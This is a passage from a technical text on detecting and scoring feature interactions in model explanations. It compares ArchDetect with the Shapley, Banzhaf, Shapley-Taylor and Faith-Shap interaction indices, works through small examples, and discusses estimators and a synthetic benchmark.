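Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores. Tsang and colleagues add an axiom for the individual scores, called Set Attribution. If a function is a sum of functions of disjoint groups of features, each group's score should equal the value of its function. For y = x₁x₂ + x₃, features 1 and 2 should together receive x₁x₂, and feature 3 should receive x₃.

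ArchAttribute meets this requirement if each group's function is zero at the baseline. For the instance (2, 3, 4) and a baseline of zeros, it gives 6 to the pair and 4 to the third feature. With a baseline of (1, 1, 1), the scores become 5 and 3. They still add up to the total change, now 8, but no longer equal the values of the function's two parts.

Tsang and colleagues state that six other methods, including Shapley interaction indices, fail the axiom. They add that integrated gradients, the path-based method mentioned earlier, would satisfy it if the analyst summed its scores within each group. This comparison is limited because the axiom concerns a group's whole joint effect, and most of the six methods are designed to measure a different quantity. A reviewer of the paper questioned the relevance of the axioms. After Tsang and colleagues replied, the reviewer still objected that neither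 the paper nor the work it cited had tested what goes wrong when a method violates them.

### What merging costs

The groups have to be disjoint because overlapping groups count some effects twice. In the example, if the analyst kept "not, good" and "very, good" as separate groups, their scores of −2 and 3 would sum to 1 instead of −1. The difference of 2 is the effect of "good" alone, which both scores include.

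Merging corrects the sum but hides the individual interactions. In the example, "not" and "very" don't interact, yet they end up in one group with k = 2 because each interacts with "good". The group's score of −1 doesn't show that "not" turns "good" negative while "very" strengthens it. An analyst can recover this by listing the kept pairs and their signed second differences next to each group.

The loss grows with the number of interacting pairs. If one word interacts with every other word in a 20-word review, those 19 pairs merge the whole review into one group. That group's ArchAttribute score is the total change in the prediction, which the analyst already knew.

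In a different setting, *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) ranks pairs with ArchDetect's score and, instead of merging them, gives each of the top K its own term in an additive model. Overlapping pairs cause no double counting because the effect of "good" alone has its own term. Such a model would reproduce the "not very good" example exactly, since the three words have no three-way interaction. But the reader has to add up several terms to learn a phrase's overall effect.

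A small k limits merging, but it also limits group size. Joining m features takes at least m − 1 pairs, so k pairs can't produce a group of more than k + 1 features. For example, if ten features interact only as a whole, all 45 of their pairs tie. The analyst has to keep at least nine of those pairs to put all ten features in one group, and may need as many as 37, because 36 pairs can all lie among nine of the features.

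### Choosing k

Tsang and colleagues kept the top three pairs for sentences and the top five for images. By the limit above, no group in those explanations could have more than four word pieces or six image regions. They give no statistical reason for choosing three and five, and say only that a threshold may be needed before merging, to show smaller interactions and keep the explanation simple.

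They also built a slider that lets a user change k. The display updates quickly because detection runs only once. In their example, a review calls a film predictable but adds that "it jumps through the expected hoops with style and even some depth". With k = 0, the display colors "predictable" and "but" as negative. At higher values of k, they merge with "jumps", "with" and "style", and the group turns positive. The model and its outputs are the same at every setting, so a word's color depends partly on the viewer's choice of k.

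One reviewer of the paper by Tsang and colleagues asked how large a score must be before two features count as interacting. Another called the threshold critical for showing interactions to users, since every pair probably has a nonzero score in a realistic model. This reviewer complained that the paper doesn't discuss how to choose the threshold meaningfully, and the published version doesn't answer the complaint.

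Another weakness of a fixed k is that it always returns k pairs. With k = 3, a nearly additive model yields three "interactions" per sentence, as does a strongly interacting one. A fixed k also selects as many pairs from a five-word sentence, which has 10, as from a 20-word review, which has 190.

An absolute cutoff avoids both problems. The square root of a pair's score has the same unit as the output, so a score of 12.25 corresponds to a typical second difference of 3.5 logits. An analyst who considers interactions below half a logit irrelevant can drop every pair scoring under 0.25. If no pair passes, the explanation contains only single features.

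Oh uses a threshold of this type to label how features act in a prediction. The default is a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output over a set of background cases, which Oh presents as the smallest effect that a user considers relevant. With this default, labels computed on fitted models matched labels computed on the true function 95% of the time, compared with 60 to 70% at 0.01 standard deviations and 97% at 0.2. Part of the gain probably comes from larger thresholds classifying more features as inactive for both the fitted models and the true function, so the figures don't identify a best value. Oh reports the threshold with every explanation.

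*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) also merges pairs into groups, but for images. It finds interacting pixels from the Hessian, the table of a model's second derivatives, so it needs access to gradients. A pair counts only if its second derivative exceeds a threshold, and a separate cap limits the number of pixels in a group. The paper tests its cutoffs directly.

They tested both settings on MobileNet, a small image classifier, and measured faithfulness by how much the model's accuracy falls when noisy interpolated values replace the highlighted pixels. Eight thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8 gave scores between 0.37 and 0.41, with no clear trend. Lowering the cap from 5,000 pixels to 250 raised the score from 0.37 to 0.42 and made the highlighted area much smaller.

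Mehrotra and colleagues take the flat results as a sign of robustness. The flat results also mean that this measure offers little help in choosing a threshold, and it evaluates the finished map of important pixels, not whether the right pixels were grouped together. Mehrotra and colleagues used five groups, which they describe as similar to the earlier work. In the earlier work, though, five was the number of pairs before merging, which can leave anywhere from one to five interacting groups.

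Because there is no accepted rule for choosing k, the safest practice is to compute the groups for a range of values and look for those that persist. For each k, the analyst can also record the gap between the sum of the scores and the true change. If "not, good" stays a separate group from k = 1 to k = 6, the exact choice of k matters little for that finding. If it merges with half the sentence at k = 2, the explanation should show both versions.

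### What the squared score hides

Squaring keeps second differences with opposite signs from canceling when ArchDetect averages them. It can also rank a strong interaction in one context above a moderate one in both. A feature pair with second differences of 4 and 0 scores 8, while a pair with 2.5 and 2.5 scores 6.25. Averaging absolute values would reverse this ranking.

ArchDetect's scores omit the sign of each interaction. In the example, "not" with "good" and "very" with "good" both receive positive scores, although the first interaction lowers the logit and the second raises it. The analyst has already computed the signed values, so keeping them takes no extra computation.

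Even the signed value can't identify the kind of interaction, as the OR and AND functions showed earlier. Their outputs follow these two patterns:

| Pattern | Neither | i only | j only | Both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Switching off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the first row, i and j could be "superb" and "wonderful" in a model where a second word of praise adds nothing. In the second row, they could be "funny" and "supposedly". Alone, "funny" raises the model's score by 1 and "supposedly" does nothing, but together they leave it at 0. If the values are the same in both contexts, ArchDetect gives both pairs a score of 1.

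Oh proposes labels that separate the two patterns by comparing a feature's effect alone, v({i}) − v(∅), with its effect in context, v(N) − v(N without i). The labels also depend on the effect of the remaining features, v(N without i) − v(∅).

The rules apply in a fixed order. A feature is inactive if its effects alone and in context are both negligible, and standalone if the two are nearly equal. It is reversed if they have opposite signs, and amplified if the effect in context is larger. Otherwise the context weakens the feature, which is redundant if the other features alone push the output in the same direction by at least half of the lost effect, and gated if they don't.

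For the two-word inputs in the table, the rules give these labels:

| Word | Effect alone | Effect in context | Effect of the other word | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 1 | 0 | 1 | redundant |
| "funny" | 1 | 0 | 0 | gated |
| "supposedly" | 0 | −1 | 1 | amplified |

"Superb" and "funny" both lose their whole effect, but the word paired with "superb" supplies that effect. "Supposedly" is labeled amplified because its own effect appears only in context, even though it cancels another word's effect.

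In "not very good", the word "good" contributes +2 alone and −0.5 in context, so it is reversed, while "not" and "very" are amplified. In the earlier example, "bad" and "awful" are redundant, although their second difference is +2 rather than negative. The sign of the second difference therefore has to be interpreted together with the direction of each word's own effect.

ArchDetect's queries include every output needed for Oh's labels. They also show which feature is the partner, information the labels don't use. In Oh's tests, the labels were right 86 to 88% of the time. Shapley interaction values did better, at 91 to 94%, when the researcher also supplied the true partner and the sign of its separate effect. The gain came mainly from redundant features, where accuracy reached about 99%. On switched-off features, both approaches stayed near 75%.

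The labels are less reliable in a single ArchDetect run than these figures suggest. Oh designed them for tabular data, averaging each effect over many background cases, whereas ArchDetect uses one baseline. When Oh instead labeled each background case separately and took the most common label, agreement with the true function fell to 42–52%, because the stepwise outputs of fitted models make individual cases look interactive. An analyst who wants labels for a sentence or a photograph should therefore average the three effects over several baselines before applying the rules.

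## Scoring pairs with Shapley interaction indices

Shapley interaction indices average the second difference over every possible context, whereas ArchDetect uses only two. The indices come from cooperative game theory. Here the features are the players, a set S of features is a coalition, and v(S) is the value of that coalition.

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a cooperative game's earnings among its players, and SHAP builds on it. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature is switched on, taken over all orders of switching the features on one at a time. The Shapley values of all features add up to v(N) − v(∅).

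An interaction index extends this idea to pairs. If Δ(T) is the second difference of i and j in context T, all the indices below score a pair as

I(i, j) = Σ w(t) Δ(T)

The sum runs over all sets T of the other p − 2 features, and t is the number of features in T. The weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of second differences. It has the same unit as the output and can be positive or negative. The indices differ only in how they weight small, medium and large sets T.

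### Four ways to weight the contexts

The table gives the weight of a single context and, for an input of 20 features, the total share of all contexts of a given size.

| Index | w(t) | None of the other 18 on | 9 on | All 18 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | t!(p−2−t)! / (p−1)! | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Banzhaf | 1 / 2^(p−2) | 0.0004% | 18.5% | 0.0004% |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 t!(p−1−t)! / p! | 10% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
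| Faith-Shap | 6 (t+1)!(p−1−t)! / (p+1)! | 1.4% | 7.5% | 1.4% |

The rows for Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap apply when pairs are the largest sets that receive a score, the usual setting for a pair detector.

Each weighting corresponds to picking a context at random by drawing a number q between 0 and 1, then switching on each of the other features independently with probability q. For the Shapley index, q is uniform, and for Banzhaf it is always one half. The density of q is 2(1 − q) for Shapley-Taylor, which favors small contexts, and 6q(1 − q) for Faith-Shap, which favors medium-sized ones.

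Dhamdhere and colleagues credit the pairwise Shapley interaction index to Owen's game-theory work of 1972. Grabisch and Roubens extended it to larger sets in 1999. Equivalently, the index is the average second difference when i and j are merged into one player and the players are put in random order, with the difference taken at the set of features that come before the merged pair. The index measures how much the Shapley value of i rises when j is permanently on instead of permanently off. Grabisch and Roubens called this relation the recursive axiom. It uniquely determines the index when combined with the condition that single features receive their Shapley values and three milder axioms: linearity (the scores of a sum of two models are the sums of their scores), symmetry (features that the model treats alike get equal scores) and dummy (a feature with no influence has no interactions).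 However, the scores of features and pairs together don't add up to the change in the prediction.

The Banzhaf interaction index, named after a measure of voting power, gives every context the same weight, so a pair's score is the expected second difference when a fair coin flip decides whether to keep each of the other features. The scores don't add up to the prediction either, but if two features are merged into one, the merged feature's score with any third feature is the sum of the two original scores. An analyst who scored word fragments can therefore get a whole word's score with another single-token word by adding the fragments' scores with that other word.

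The Shapley-Taylor index puts all features in random order, without gluing i and j together, and takes the second difference at the set of features that come before both. Each other feature has a one in three chance of coming before both, so the context holds 6 of the 18 other features on average, against 9 for the Shapley index. Single features get their effect alone, v({i}) − v(∅). The scores of all features and pairs are then complete, which game theorists call efficient. Several indices have this property. Dhamdhere and colleagues single theirs out by adding the axiom that an effect requiring a whole group of features must not contribute to the scores of smaller sets, except sets of the largest size that the explanation covers.

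Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from approximation. They fit the function

v(S) ≈ constant + scores of the features in S + scores of the pairs in S

to the model's outputs on all hybrids by weighted least squares. The fit has to be exact for the baseline and the instance, which gives efficiency. A hybrid with s features on, for s between 1 and p − 1, has a weight proportional to

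(p − 1) / [C(p, s) · s · (p − s)]

where C(p, s) is the number of sets of that size. With only single features in the formula, these weights produce the Shapley values. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other weighting satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency together. If all hybrids instead have equal weight and no fit has to be exact, the pair scores are the Banzhaf scores, so Banzhaf is also a best approximation, by a different yardstick.

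### A three-word example

Take the phrase "hardly a laugh riot", with "a" always on. The other three words have these invented logits:

| Words present | Logit |
|---|---|
| none, or any one word | 0 |
| "laugh", "riot" | 5 |
| "hardly", "laugh" | 0 |
| "hardly", "riot" | 0 |
| all three | −1 |

The second difference of "laugh" and "riot" is 5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 5 when "hardly" is absent and −1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = −1 when it is present. For "hardly" and "laugh", it is 0 when "riot" is absent and −1 − 0 − 5 + 0 = −6 when it is present. For "hardly" and "riot", it is likewise 0 when "laugh" is absent and −6 when it is present.

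With three features, each pair has only two contexts, the empty one and the one containing the third feature. The Shapley, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap indices give each context a weight of one half, while Shapley-Taylor gives two thirds to the empty context and one third to the other.

| Pair | Shapley, Banzhaf, Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| "laugh", "riot" | (5 − 1)/2 = 2 | (2·5 − 1)/3 = 3 |
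| "hardly", "laugh" | (0 − 6)/2 = −3 | (0 − 6)/3 = −2 |
| "hardly", "riot" | −3 | −2 |

The order of the pairs also changes. A detector that keeps only the pair with the largest absolute score returns "laugh, riot" under Shapley-Taylor and one of the "hardly" pairs under the other three indices.

The three indices agree on the sign of each pair's score but score the single words differently. Shapley-Taylor gives each word 0, its effect alone, and its pair scores of 3, −2 and −2 sum to −1, the true change in the prediction. Faith-Shap gives each word +1 and the pairs 2, −3 and −3, and all six scores also sum to −1. The Shapley interaction index gives the single words their Shapley values, which are −2 for "hardly" and 0.5 for each of the others. These already sum to −1, so adding its pair scores of 2, −3 and −3 gives −5.

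In the same example, Faith-Shap's scores give the better approximation. The function fitted with them misses the output by 1 on each of the six hybrids between baseline and instance. With Shapley-Taylor's scores, the function matches the output on the three single-word hybrids and misses it by 2 on the three two-word hybrids. With three features, all six hybrids have equal weight, so the total squared error is 6 for Faith-Shap and 12 for Shapley-Taylor.

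With four features, all four indices can give different scores. Suppose the cat classifier from earlier also requires whiskers, and returns 1 only if all four parts are present. The second difference of ear and nose is 1 in the full context, where both other parts are present, and 0 in the other three contexts. The pair's score is therefore the index's weight for the full context, which is 1/3 for Shapley, 3/10 for Faith-Shap, 1/4 for Banzhaf and 1/6 for Shapley-Taylor.

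### The maximum order

These differences come from effects that need three or more features. In a model with only single and pairwise effects, a pair has the same second difference in every context, and all four indices equal it. In the earlier example, "not very good", all four would give −3.5, +1 and 0 for the three word pairs.

Recall that the output splits into one term for each set of features. A term for a set of m features adds to the score of every pair inside that set, and the share depends on the index:

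| Size of the set, m | Shapley: 1/(m−1) | Banzhaf: 1/2^(m−2) | Shapley-Taylor: 2/[m(m−1)] | Faith-Shap: 6/[m(m+1)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 3/10 |
| 10 | 1/9 | 1/256 | 1/45 | 3/55 |

Shapley-Taylor divides each term equally among its pairs of features, so the pair scores add up to the term. With the Shapley interaction index, the pair scores for a term with m features add up to m/2 times the term, or five times for ten features. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this inflation. Faith-Shap's pair scores also add up to more than the term, about 2.5 times for ten features, but negative scores for the single features cancel the excess.

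The last two columns assume that the analyst asked for scores only for single features and pairs. The size of the largest set that gets a score is called the maximum order, here two. A pair's Shapley and Banzhaf scores don't depend on the maximum order, but its Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores do, because those two methods divide the whole change in the prediction among the sets that get scores.

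In the "laugh riot" example, raising the maximum order to 3 gives the triple its own score of −6. Both indices then score "laugh, riot" at 5 and both pairs containing "hardly" at 0. The model hasn't changed, but the only interaction involving "hardly" is now the triple. In general, at order 3 the Shapley-Taylor score of a pair is its second difference with all other features off. Contexts where other features are on now affect only the scores of triples, and a 20-word review has 1,140 triples.

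Either order is valid, but two runs are comparable only if they use the same order, and a report of a Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap score is incomplete without the order.

Tsai and colleagues support their index with an example in which a rival gives odd-looking scores, as do Dhamdhere and colleagues. In Tsai and colleagues' example, 11 people can work on a task that needs at least two. The payoff is the number of people taking part, minus 0.1 for each pair of them. Tsai and colleagues argue that a pair should score about −0.1. Faith-Shap gives −0.091 and Banzhaf −0.114, but the Shapley index gives 0 and Shapley-Taylor +0.1. If the penalty is 0.2 per pair, Shapley-Taylor gives every individual and every pair a score of zero.

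This example is less decisive than it looks. With no one else present, two people earn 1.9 together and nothing separately, which is a strong positive interaction. Shapley-Taylor gives that one context 18% of the weight, while Faith-Shap gives it 4.5%. Whether 18% is too much depends on how much the analyst cares about nearly empty inputs.

Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a model in which three features contribute 1 each, plus an extra c when all three are present. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2. They object that each pair should get c/3, as it does under their own index, but c/3 is the natural answer only if the pairs' scores should add up to c.

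### From scores to detected pairs

To detect interactions with any of these indices, the analyst scores all pairs, ranks them by absolute score, and keeps either the top k or every pair above a threshold, along with the signs of their scores. A threshold such as half a logit means the same here as it did for the square root of an ArchDetect score, since both are in logits.

Efficiency matters less for detection than the papers' emphasis on it suggests. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged, and the scores of pairs removed by the cutoff don't need to be summed. The weights matter more because they determine which contexts dominate. Averaging before taking the absolute value also lets opposite signs cancel, which ArchDetect avoids by squaring first.

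Dhamdhere and colleagues used their index in this way on a convolutional network trained on film reviews. They scored word pairs in a hundred test sentences and picked out those with large interactions. In "A crisp psychological drama", the interaction between "A" and "crisp" accounted for 0.48 of the total change in the prediction. They interpreted this as a bonus for praise at the start of a review, since "A" alone has almost no effect.

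Dhamdhere and colleagues also trained a random forest on 13 features to predict house prices. Most of the strongly interacting pairs were substitutes. For example, two features that each lowered the predicted price had a positive interaction. The researchers suspect this is because the features are correlated.

### Computing the scores exactly

An exact score needs the model's outputs on all 2^p hybrids, as the full test does, and the same outputs are enough to compute all four indices. At 100 queries a second, collecting them takes 82 seconds for the 13 house-price features and five and a half minutes for 15 features, so an analyst with 15 features or fewer has little reason to estimate the scores instead.

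Dhamdhere and colleagues extended exact computation to sentences by ranking the words with integrated gradients and then enumerating hybrids of only the most influential ones. A pair gets no score if either word is left out, however strongly the two interact.

Even after the model outputs have been collected, computing Faith-Shap can take a lot of memory. The software library *shapiq* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) provides exact and approximate methods for these indices. According to *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), the library's exact mode for Faith-Shap builds a table with 2^p rows and 2^p columns for p features. At eight bytes per entry, that takes 8.6 gigabytes for 15 features and 8.8 terabytes for 20.

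Kim and Lee replace the table with a tensor train, a chain of small tables with one for each feature. The Faith-Shap formula consists of the terms for each set plus a correction whose coefficients depend only on two set sizes, so the algorithm can process the features one at a time, keeping two running counts. On six datasets with 8 to 20 features, they report that it runs up to 85 times faster than *shapiq*'s exact mode and uses up to 290 times less memory. It processes 20 features in under 10 seconds.

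The method makes no assumption about the model and returns exact scores, but it needs all 2^p outputs first. If the model answers 100 queries a second, collecting the outputs takes almost three hours, before those 10 seconds of computation. The gain matters when queries are fast, or when someone needs exact scores to check an estimator.

### Estimating the scores from a sample

Orderings give the simplest estimator for the Shapley-Taylor index:

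1. Put the features in random order.
2. For each pair, take as the context all features that come before both of its members.
3. Query the four outputs and compute the second difference.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the results for each pair.

Pairs share many of these outputs, so one order needs only (p² + p + 2)/2 queries to give every pair one second difference. For 20 features that is 211 queries, half of ArchDetect's 422. Two random orders therefore take as many queries as ArchDetect, but two are far too few for a stable average. A hundred orders take about 21,000 queries, or three and a half minutes.

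If a pair's second difference varies across contexts with a standard deviation of 1 logit, sampling a hundred orders gives a standard error of 0.1. But a 20-word review has 190 pairs, and if all had a true score of zero and this much variation, about two would exceed 0.25 in absolute value by chance. ArchDetect has no sampling error. An analyst who estimates an index should save the standard error of every pair and repeat the run with a different random seed before reporting a pair near the cutoff.

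The random choice of q described earlier gives a similar way to estimate all four indices, but each sample needs four queries per pair. Sampling each of the 190 pairs in a 20-word review once takes 760 queries.

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, note that each of the three definitions proposed by then needed its own approximation technique. Their estimator replaces these with a single procedure in which every query counts toward every pair:

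1. Draw a random hybrid and record the output.
2. For each pair, add the output with a plus sign if the hybrid contains both features or neither, and with a minus sign if it contains only one.
3. Before adding it, multiply the output by the index's weight for that context and divide it by the probability of drawing that hybrid.
4. Divide each total by the number of hybrids.

Only the weights in step 3 change from one index to another. The estimate's weakness is that it sums raw outputs, which may be large and have to cancel, whereas each sample from an ordering is already a difference between outputs.

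Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) derive the variance of this estimator in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. For the Shapley index of a pair among 20 features, with hybrids drawn evenly over sizes, their formula gives a standard deviation of at most 7.6 M/√m, where M is the largest absolute output and m is the number of queries. With logits up to 5 and 2,000 queries, the limit is 0.85 logits, and a standard deviation that large would hide most interactions. Subtracting a typical output from every output first lowers M without changing the interactions. For a fixed number of queries, the bound on the variance grows in proportion to p for pairs and p² for triples.

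Stratified sampling reduces the noise by sorting the hybrids into groups. For a given pair, each group fixes which of the two features are on and how many of the others are on. With 20 features, that makes 4 × 19 = 76 groups. The analyst averages the outputs within each group and combines the averages using the known weights, so differences between small and large hybrids no longer add noise. Each output can still be used for every pair, since each hybrid falls into one group per pair. Eight groups contain only one hybrid each, and ArchDetect uses the outputs of these eight hybrids. SVARM-IQ (2024) uses this kind of stratification to estimate interaction indices.

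Weighted regression suits Faith-Shap best because the index is itself a regression:

1. Draw a sample of hybrids, favoring those with very few or very many features on, and query them.
2. Describe each hybrid by one on/off variable for each feature and one for each pair, which is on if both features are.
3. Fit a linear function of these variables to the outputs with the Faith-Shap weights, corrected for the uneven sampling, and force it to match the baseline and the instance.
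4. Read the pair scores off the coefficients.

The function has 211 coefficients for 20 features and 821 for 40, including the constant. The sample has to be at least that large and should be several times larger, because effects of three or more features act as noise in the fit. KernelSHAP-IQ, also from 2024, estimates Shapley interactions by weighted least squares. Thies and colleagues describe it as accurate but impractical with few model evaluations, and SHAP-IQ as fast but inaccurate. They propose a method that competes with both, so their assessment needs support from the benchmark below.

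### Proxy models and tensor networks

An analyst can train a second model, or proxy, to imitate the first and compute the proxy's interactions, instead of averaging the sampled outputs directly. The analyst can then get any number of further scores from the proxy with almost no extra computation, but their accuracy depends on how closely the proxy matches the original model.

Thies and colleagues propose ProxySHAP, which fits an ensemble of decision trees to predict the model's output from the on/off switches. They show how to compute the ensemble's exact interaction scores in polynomial time. Two features can interact in a tree only if both appear on the same path from the root to a leaf, so most pairs can be ruled out immediately.

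The proxy's scores contain errors where the trees don't match the model. Because the indices are linear, the model's score for a pair equals the proxy's score plus the score of the leftover (the model's output minus the proxy's). ProxySHAP can estimate the leftover's score with SHAP-IQ, using the same sampled hybrids. The leftover is usually much smaller than the output, so this estimate has much less noise than before, though some remains. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. For larger inputs, it needs a budget far above p^(k−1), where k is the maximum order. In their tests with medium-sized inputs, that meant more than 10,000 queries.

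ProxySHAP had lower error than five other estimators, including SHAP-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ, at both small and large budgets, often by orders of magnitude. The comparison covered 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, usually with 30 predictions from each. The error measure was the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared true scores, so an estimator that returns zero for every pair gets 1. The best earlier estimators were ProxySPEX, a proxy method for long inputs, at small budgets and KernelSHAP-IQ at large ones.

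Many of the tabular models were themselves ensembles of boosted trees, which favors a tree proxy. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that the advantage held on models without trees, such as vision transformers and language models. A simple linear proxy with pair variables was also competitive and sometimes better, though it requires too much computation when there are many features. Tuning the trees' settings lowered the error substantially compared with the default version.

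In a test on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, the method took about ten times as long with the correction, and the interaction scores were no better. The test used 60 to 72 image patches and words as features and up to 100,000 queries, and the result suggests skipping the correction in similar cases. Even without it, the method beat the regression that researchers had designed for CLIP.

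Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, instead imitate the model with a tensor network, a large table of coefficients stored as many small connected tables. Scoring a pair among p features then takes 4(p − 1) evaluations of the network, or 76 for 20 features, and none of the original model. The paper reports that this is 25 to 1,000 times as fast as KernelSHAP-IQ at comparable accuracy on standard tabular datasets. One fitted network can also serve a group of similar inputs.

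They prove that if the imitation is within ε of the model on every hybrid, a pair's Shapley score is within 4ε of the true one. The factor is 4 because a second difference combines four outputs. An error of 0.1 logits could shift a pair's score by 0.4, close to the half-logit cutoff. The condition is also hard to verify, since a good fit on a few thousand hybrids doesn't rule out a large error on the remaining million.

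For graph inputs such as molecules, *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) connects the small tables in the same pattern as the graph's nodes. This needs fewer parameters, but it assumes that interactions are mostly local and that distant nodes affect each other only through the nodes between them. The paper reports a cosine similarity above 0.99 to exact Shapley values with as few as 50 queries, but only for single nodes. Pair scores are harder to recover because they depend on differences between outputs, and the imitation may predict each output well but still get the differences wrong.

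## How the choice of contexts decides which interactions are found

A detector can report an interaction only if the pair interacts in a context that the detector tests and weights heavily enough. ArchDetect tests two contexts, one with all other features on and one with all of them off. The Shapley-type indices put most of their weight on the contexts in between, which helps only if the estimator samples contexts where the pair interacts.

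### A conjunction and a five-of-ten rule

A conjunction of n features returns 1 if all n are present and 0 otherwise. As with the cat classifier, a pair's second difference is 1 when the other n − 2 features are all on and 0 in every other context, so ArchDetect gives every pair 1/2 for any n above 2. The indices give a pair the share listed earlier for a set of n features, which shrinks as n grows:

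| Detector | Score of each pair | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Shapley | 1/(n−1) | 0.053 |
| Faith-Shap | 6/[n(n+1)] | 0.014 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 2/[n(n−1)] | 0.0053 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2^(n−2) | 0.0000038 |

Suppose 20 words add 5 logits only when all of them are present. The Shapley index scores each pair at 0.26 logits, below a cutoff of 0.5, although the 20 words together decide the prediction. ArchDetect scores each pair at 12.5, which corresponds to a typical second difference of 3.5 logits.

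A reviewer of the paper by Tsang and colleagues proposed a function that has the opposite effect. It looks at ten features and returns 1 if exactly five of them are on. For any pair, the second difference depends only on how many of the other eight features are on:

| Others on | Number of contexts | Both on | One on | Neither on | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
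| 4 | 70 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| any other number | 74 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every pair of features interacts in 182 of its 256 contexts, or 71%. ArchDetect tests each pair in only two contexts, with the other eight features all off or all on, so it gives every pair a score of 0.

The exact Shapley index also gives 0, even though it averages over all 256 contexts. It weights each context size equally, so the differences cancel: (1 − 2 + 1)/9 = 0. The same thing happens with any function that depends only on the number of features that are on. If g(s) is the output with s of p features on, the index works out to

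[g(p) − g(p−1) − g(1) + g(0)] / (p − 1)

The outputs for middle-sized inputs drop out of the sum. Shapley-Taylor also gives 0 here, and Faith-Shap gives −0.012. Banzhaf gives each context equal weight, rather than each context size, so its value is (56 − 140 + 56)/256 = −0.11.

The output in this example is 0 for both the instance and the baseline, so there is arguably nothing to explain. If the function instead returns 1 when at least five of the ten features are on, the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the instance. The second difference is +1 with three other features on, −1 with four, and 0 otherwise. ArchDetect and the Shapley index still give every pair 0, while Shapley-Taylor gives 0.022 and Banzhaf gives −0.055.

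An image classifier could plausibly behave like this, for example if it recognizes a dog whenever half of the dog is visible. Hiding any two regions then changes nothing, and showing only two regions is not enough for it to recognize the dog. The output does not change in either of ArchDetect's contexts, so ArchAttribute gives every region a score of 0 and leaves the whole change of 1 unexplained.

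### Signed and squared averages

Tsang and colleagues describe a thorough version of their score, which averages the squared second difference over all contexts, where each of the other features is on or off with equal probability. They present ArchDetect's two contexts as a way to estimate this average. In the examples above, the estimate is far too low for the five-of-ten rule, where the full average is (56 × 1 + 70 × 4 + 56 × 1)/256 = 1.53 and ArchDetect returns 0. It is far too high for the conjunction of 20 features, where the full average is 1/262,144 and ArchDetect returns 0.5.

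ArchDetect is therefore better understood as a different measure with its own justification. Tsang and colleagues argue that the full context contains the interactions responsible for the prediction, and that the empty context matches the one ArchAttribute uses. These two contexts are a reasonable choice for explaining one prediction, because a typical random context is missing half of the review, and an analyst may not care how the model treats such a text.

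Squaring the differences matters as much as the choice of contexts. The average squared difference equals the square of the average difference plus the variance of the differences across contexts. For the five-of-ten rule, the average difference is the Banzhaf score of −0.11, whose square is 0.012. The other 1.52 is variance, which a signed index leaves out.

The squared average has the opposite weakness, because positive and negative differences don't cancel once they are squared. Suppose the placeholders make a pair's second difference +0.5 in half of the contexts and −0.5 in the other half. Its squared average is 0.25, however many contexts the analyst adds. A pair with a steady difference of 0.5 has the same squared average. The signed averages are 0 and 0.5, so the analyst needs the signed average as well as the squared one to tell the two pairs apart.

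### The synthetic benchmark

Tsang and colleagues tested ArchDetect on four functions of 40 features, for which they knew the interacting pairs. Every feature is 1 in the instance and −1 in the baseline, and each function includes the plain sum of all 40 features. The interactions differ:

- F1 contains products of pairs, which interact equally in every context. Of the 780 possible pairs, 145 interact.
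- F2 contains one conjunction of features 1 to 20 and another of features 11 to 30. Here 335 pairs interact.
- F3 uses the same two sets, but its first conjunction requires features 1 to 20 to have their baseline values.
- F4 contains a conjunction of features 11 to 30 and a condition on three features, two of which must have their instance values and one its baseline value. Here 193 pairs interact.

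The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen interacting pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-interacting one. Ties count as half, so a detector that gives every pair the same score gets 0.5.

| Detector | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley index | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Shapley-Taylor, published version | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
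| Shapley-Taylor, preprint | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Two-way ANOVA | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Two-way ANOVA is a classical statistical test that compares group averages, and Neural Interaction Detection finds interactions from the weights of a neural network. Tsang and colleagues say the other methods scored low because they were not designed to detect these interactions.

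That explanation can't be right for the Shapley index. The conjunctions in the benchmark jump from −1 to 1, so by the formula above the exact index is 2/19 (about 0.11) for a pair in one conjunction of F2, 0.21 for a pair in both, and 0 for every other pair. These scores rank the pairs perfectly, for an AUC of 1.0. Even the Banzhaf index would rank F2 perfectly if computed exactly, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

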